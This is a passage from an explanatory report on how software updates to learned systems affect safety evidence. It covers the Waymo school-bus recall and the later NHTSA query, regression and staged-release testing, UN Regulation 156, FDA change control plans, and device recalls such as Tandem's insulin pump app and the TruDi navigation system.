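FDA's system covers a wider range of events, because a malfunction counts even if nobody was hurt. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, and patients can report voluntarily. But a report doesn't establish that the device caused the harm, and the maker largely decides how much of the device's log to include in its own report. Learned software can also fail without anyone noticing a malfunction. If a program outlines a tumour but leaves out its edge, and the cancer returns two years later, the clinic may have no reason to suspect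 the outline. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined FDA's reports on about 950 devices with AI functions and concluded that the system was inadequate for judging their safety.

The FDA's recent changes mostly affect how quickly people can find information. In September 2025 it extended its early alerts about potentially high-risk problems to all medical devices, and in March 2026 it began merging its separate adverse event databases into one. Neither change requires a maker to attach the decision log. For an insulin overdose, that log would usually be a short table of glucose readings, commands and doses.

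## Changing the software after approval

Once engineers have learned from a log what went wrong, they usually change the software. The car or pump then runs a version that nobody tested before release, so some of the evidence behind the original approval may no longer apply. A retrained model can do better on average and still fail in a situation the old model handled.

Suppose an old driving model fails in 100 of 100,000 recorded situations and its replacement fails in 60. The new model may have fixed 70 of the old failures and added 30 of its own. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues call these new failures "negative flips" and show that they occur even when overall accuracy improves. Retraining adjusts numbers that many different outputs depend on, so engineers can't confine the change to the cases they wanted to fix. The update is probably worth having if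 the 30 new failures are scattered among odd, harmless situations, but not if they all involve children crossing the road. Engineers can't distinguish these cases by the total number of failures, which is 60 in both.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released driving software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release.

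On 22 September a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency knew of only one documented incident, but thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

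The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to review video from its bus cameras. The district found a series of violations that none of its bus drivers had reported, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Waymo had also noticed its cars passing school buses more often, and its engineers traced the cause in October. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November.

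Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after 5 November. In one of the five, a car passed a school bus while a student was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates weren't working and demanded a pause during school bus hours, which Waymo refused. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district's 19 videos run only to 14 November. The rollout finished on 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software.

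That can't explain a violation on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). Topka had emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf on 24 November to ask whether it planned to file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on one on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, reporting 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Every car already had the fix, so the recall was mostly paperwork, but it put Waymo's description of the defect and the remedy on record.

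The district also lent Waymo seven buses in early December for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January, and Education Week (2026) gives 23. One of the January violations was the case in which a remote agent wrongly answered "No", so the fault Waymo recalled was probably not the only reason its cars passed buses.

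Austin's numbers are too small to show whether the fix helped. Austin counted about 1.5 violations a week before the fix, and four or five in the roughly five and a half school weeks after it. The old rate would have produced about eight in that time, but a drop that large would happen by chance alone 10 to 20% of the time.

Waymo said at the time that the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year in Austin, or about 1,000 in five and a half school weeks. Waymo's cars would therefore have to make up about 0.5% of the traffic around school buses just to match human drivers. Outsiders can't check the company's claim without knowing the cars' actual share of that traffic.

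### What NHTSA's new query has and hasn't established

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed the 2025 investigation and opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, and that the agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

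Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Both this and NHTSA's finding could be true if most of the later incidents happened over the winter. But a car can pass a bus without being cited. All of Austin's 519 buses have cameras, so few violations there probably go unnoticed, but a district without cameras could miss most of them. Schools also close for much of the summer.

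"Most" is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA sent its query almost a year after the fix. If there were 30 incidents in those two months and 40 in the roughly eight school months that followed, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 15 to 5. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures.

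The query therefore hasn't established that the fix failed, though cars evidently kept passing buses afterward. The later incidents could come from remnants of the original fault, wrong answers by remote agents, or a fault in a later release, and each would need a different repair. No published account of the bus incidents mentions an injured child.

### Testing the new version against the old

A careful update starts with impact analysis, in which engineers trace everything that uses the output they are about to change. In Waymo's case, a trace from the prediction software would lead to the feature for priority vehicles, and from there to every situation in which a car should stay stopped near a bus. Engineers can also use the trace to identify which parts of the safety case need new evidence. Impact analysis is much less useful for a single end-to-end model, because retraining could affect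 anything the model does.

Engineers next run regression tests, which repeat situations that earlier versions failed and situations they handled well. These situations have to be kept out of the training data, or the new model may memorise the answers. Each test also has to run long enough to catch the fault. Waymo's August software would have passed a test that ended as soon as the car stopped for the bus, because the fault appeared only afterwards. That test has to continue until the bus folds in its stop arm.

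Deciding what counts as a pass is difficult. In a suite of 50,000 scenarios, almost any update will change some borderline results, so a developer that allowed no new failures would rarely release anything. A more practical rule would block any update that adds a failure likely to cause serious injury and require a person to review each of the other new failures.

Silent parallel running (see the section on rare situations) should be good at finding a fault like this one. When the version in control keeps waiting for the bus and the silent version plans to drive on, engineers can see the disagreement without a simulator, and they can run the comparison across the whole fleet.

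### Releasing to a few cars first

In a staged release, the developer installs the update on a small share of the fleet, watches for problems, and then widens the release. This works well for common faults. The table shows how it would work for a fault that causes one incident per million miles in a fleet of 2,000 cars driving two million miles a week. These figures are close to the real ones. The violations counted in Austin alone come to about one per 1.3 million miles of Waymo's national driving.

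| Share of the fleet | Miles a week | Average wait for the first incident | Wait for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 50 weeks | 150 weeks |
| 10% | 200,000 | 5 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 100% | 2 million | Half a week | 1.5 weeks |

A developer that spent two weeks at each of the first two stages would probably see nothing wrong, and the fault would appear within days of the full release. Waymo's experience was similar. Its August software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first incident the company later traced to the fault happened on 22 September.

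The developer can make the first cars more likely to meet school buses by choosing where and when they drive. Twenty cars that spend term-time mornings near schools, with safety drivers on board, would meet far more school buses than 20 cars picked at random. If the release were staged in July, the cars would meet hardly any.

The developer should also decide in advance what will stop the release, because people who want to launch a product can usually explain away one bad result. If the old version would cause an average of 0.1 incidents during a stage, an equally good new version would cause two or more in only about one release in 200. Two incidents are therefore a sensible reason to stop, though a single incident is enough if it is as serious as hitting a pedestrian.

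Stopping is more useful if the developer can roll the cars back to the previous version. Waymo's recall report describes a repair to the new software and doesn't mention a rollback. Rolling back would have removed the fault, but also any improvements in the August release. In a medical device, rollback can create new hazards. If an insulin pump returns to an older controller and loses its record of recent doses, it could give more insulin while the last dose is still working.

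When a software fix is installed in stages, the cars still waiting for it keep the fault. Waymo took 12 days to install its school bus fix. A faster rollout would have left fewer cars with the fault during that time, but any error in the fix would have reached the whole fleet sooner.

### Do the old miles still count?

Strictly speaking, miles driven with an old version of the software are evidence about that version only. But the brakes, sensors and most of the code may be the same after an update, so discarding all those miles would be too strict. Counting them in full assumes that the update made nothing worse, and the developer is still trying to find out whether that is true.

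A cautious assessor can put a number on that assumption. Let A be the claim that the old version meets the safety target, and B the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. If both are true, the new version also meets the target, so:

P(new version meets the target) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

If the assessor is 95% sure that the old version meets the target and 90% sure that the new version is no worse, then the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the target before it has driven anywhere. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues develop a fuller version of this approach in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020). Small doubts add up over many updates. If the assessor is 99% sure that each of 20 updates made nothing worse, the minimum confidence falls from 95% to 75%, and evidence from further driving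 is needed to make up the difference.

How quickly an assessor can judge a new version on its own record depends on the type of harm. At two million miles a week, a version that stays in use for six weeks drives 12 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 45 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 8 at their long-run rate, so the assessor can judge each version separately. Human drivers would have only 2.5 crashes involving a serious injury or death. A version as dangerous as human drivers would have about an 8% chance of having no such crash in six weeks, so for these crashes the assessor still needs the miles driven by earlier versions.

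Old evidence about a component can also become unreliable when nobody has changed the component itself. Before August 2025, millions of miles of driving suggested that Waymo's feature for priority vehicles was safe around school buses. That was no longer good evidence once the predictions used by the feature changed.

### Rules for updating a car

UN Regulation 156, which governments adopted in 2020, covers software updates for vehicles in countries that use type approval. An authority first audits the maker's procedures for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must identify which vehicles will receive it, check that it is compatible with them, work out which other systems it could affect, and record whether it changes anything the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, the maker must return to the authority.

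The regulation also gives approved software an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For instance, R157SWIN identifies the software behind an approval for automated lane keeping. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and look up what the authority approved. The maker has to change the identifier only when an update requires a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same identifier can therefore have different software, if the maker judged that the difference didn't affect the approval. An accident investigator would also need the exact software version.

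Cars must be able to return to their previous software, or go into a safe state, if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement doesn't cover updates that install correctly but make the car drive worse. The maker has to catch those by testing and monitoring.

The United States has no federal equivalent, so a company can change its driving software at any time. The recall process dates from a time when fixing a car meant permanently replacing a part. Waymo may have installed many releases since November 2025, so NHTSA may now have to judge a remedy that later software has partly overwritten. Waymo told reporters that it supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

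### Agreeing on changes in advance

The maker of an FDA-cleared device normally decides whether a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, the maker has to file a new submission and wait. Insulet waited 176 days to offer a lower glucose target. Waiting that long for each round of retraining would discourage makers from improving a learned model.

A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review future changes to a device when it reviews the device itself. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. A significant change to the plan itself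 needs a new submission, and a change outside the plan may need one.

Consider an invented program that outlines the bladder on scans for radiotherapy. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the maker and FDA agree |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining on new scans of adults from scanner models already listed |
| Test data | 400 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, including 60 of patients with metal hip implants |
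| Limits | Average overlap with experts' outlines no lower than before, and no more than 0.02 lower for any listed group of patients |
| Past failures | The new version must pass all 25 scans on which earlier versions made serious errors |
| Release | Two hospitals for four weeks, with a return to the old version if clinicians substantially correct more than 10% of outlines |
| Needs new review | Outlining tumours, treating children, or using outlines without a clinician's check |

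Overlap runs from 0 (the outlines don't touch) to 1 (they match exactly). Suppose retraining raises the average overlap from 0.90 to 0.92 but lowers it from 0.86 to 0.81 for patients with hip implants. The overlap falls for them because metal causes streaks in the scan and the new training data contained few such patients. The update would pass under a plan with only the first limit, but the drop of 0.05 breaks the limit for that group, so the maker can't release it. The maker also can't relax that limit to 0.06 without going back to FDA.

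The main weakness of such a plan is that the maker and FDA have to think of the right patient groups beforehand. If nobody had listed patients with hip implants, a program that worked worse for them would have been approved under a plan FDA had already accepted. The four-week trial might still reveal the problem if the two hospitals treat enough patients with implants and the clinicians don't simply accept the outlines.

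Few devices have a plan so far. FDA had authorised about 1,000 AI-enabled devices by the time its guidance on plans became final in December 2024, nearly all of them without one. A maker can't add a plan to an existing device without a new submission, so plans will spread mostly as makers submit new products and major revisions. The EU's AI Act similarly allows a high-risk system that keeps learning after sale to change without another assessment, if the maker specified the changes at the first one.

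### The app that drained a pump

In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump. Both the app and the pump use conventional software. The app could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system would restart it each time. Each restart increased Bluetooth traffic with the pump, which drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down sooner than its wearer expected and stop delivering insulin.

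FDA put the recall in its most serious class. It covered 85,863 devices in the United States. By mid-April 2024, Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries and no reports of deaths. Users had to install a corrected version of the app. The pump gives a warning before its battery runs out, but at night the warning helps only if it wakes the wearer.

A regression test that compared doses before and after the update would have missed the fault, because it didn't affect the dose calculation. An impact analysis would have had to follow the change from the phone, through the radio link, to the pump's battery. Running the new app overnight with a real pump, and deliberately crashing the app, would have been a more useful test. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would also have had a good chance of catching the fault, since one that leads to hundreds of injury reports in a couple of months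 is common enough to appear early.

### Injuries after AI was added to TruDi

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to the system. In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of what happened after the change.

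Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change to TruDi, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients each had a stroke after an artery was damaged. Both sued in Texas, alleging that the AI had contributed to their injuries, and one also argues that TruDi was safer before the change.

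Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI with the injuries. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

Such reports can't establish cause. They rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but surgeons may also have used TruDi more often. If they used it nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. News of the AI or of a lawsuit can also lead people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored. Even a navigation system without AI can show an instrument in the wrong place, for example if the patient's head has shifted since the surgeon matched it to the scan.

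The increase is still large enough to deserve investigation. Integra could help by publishing the number of operations performed with each software version. When a hospital has kept the recordings from an operation that went wrong, engineers could also replay them through the version from before AI was added. If the older software shows the instrument in the same wrong place, the AI probably didn't cause the error.
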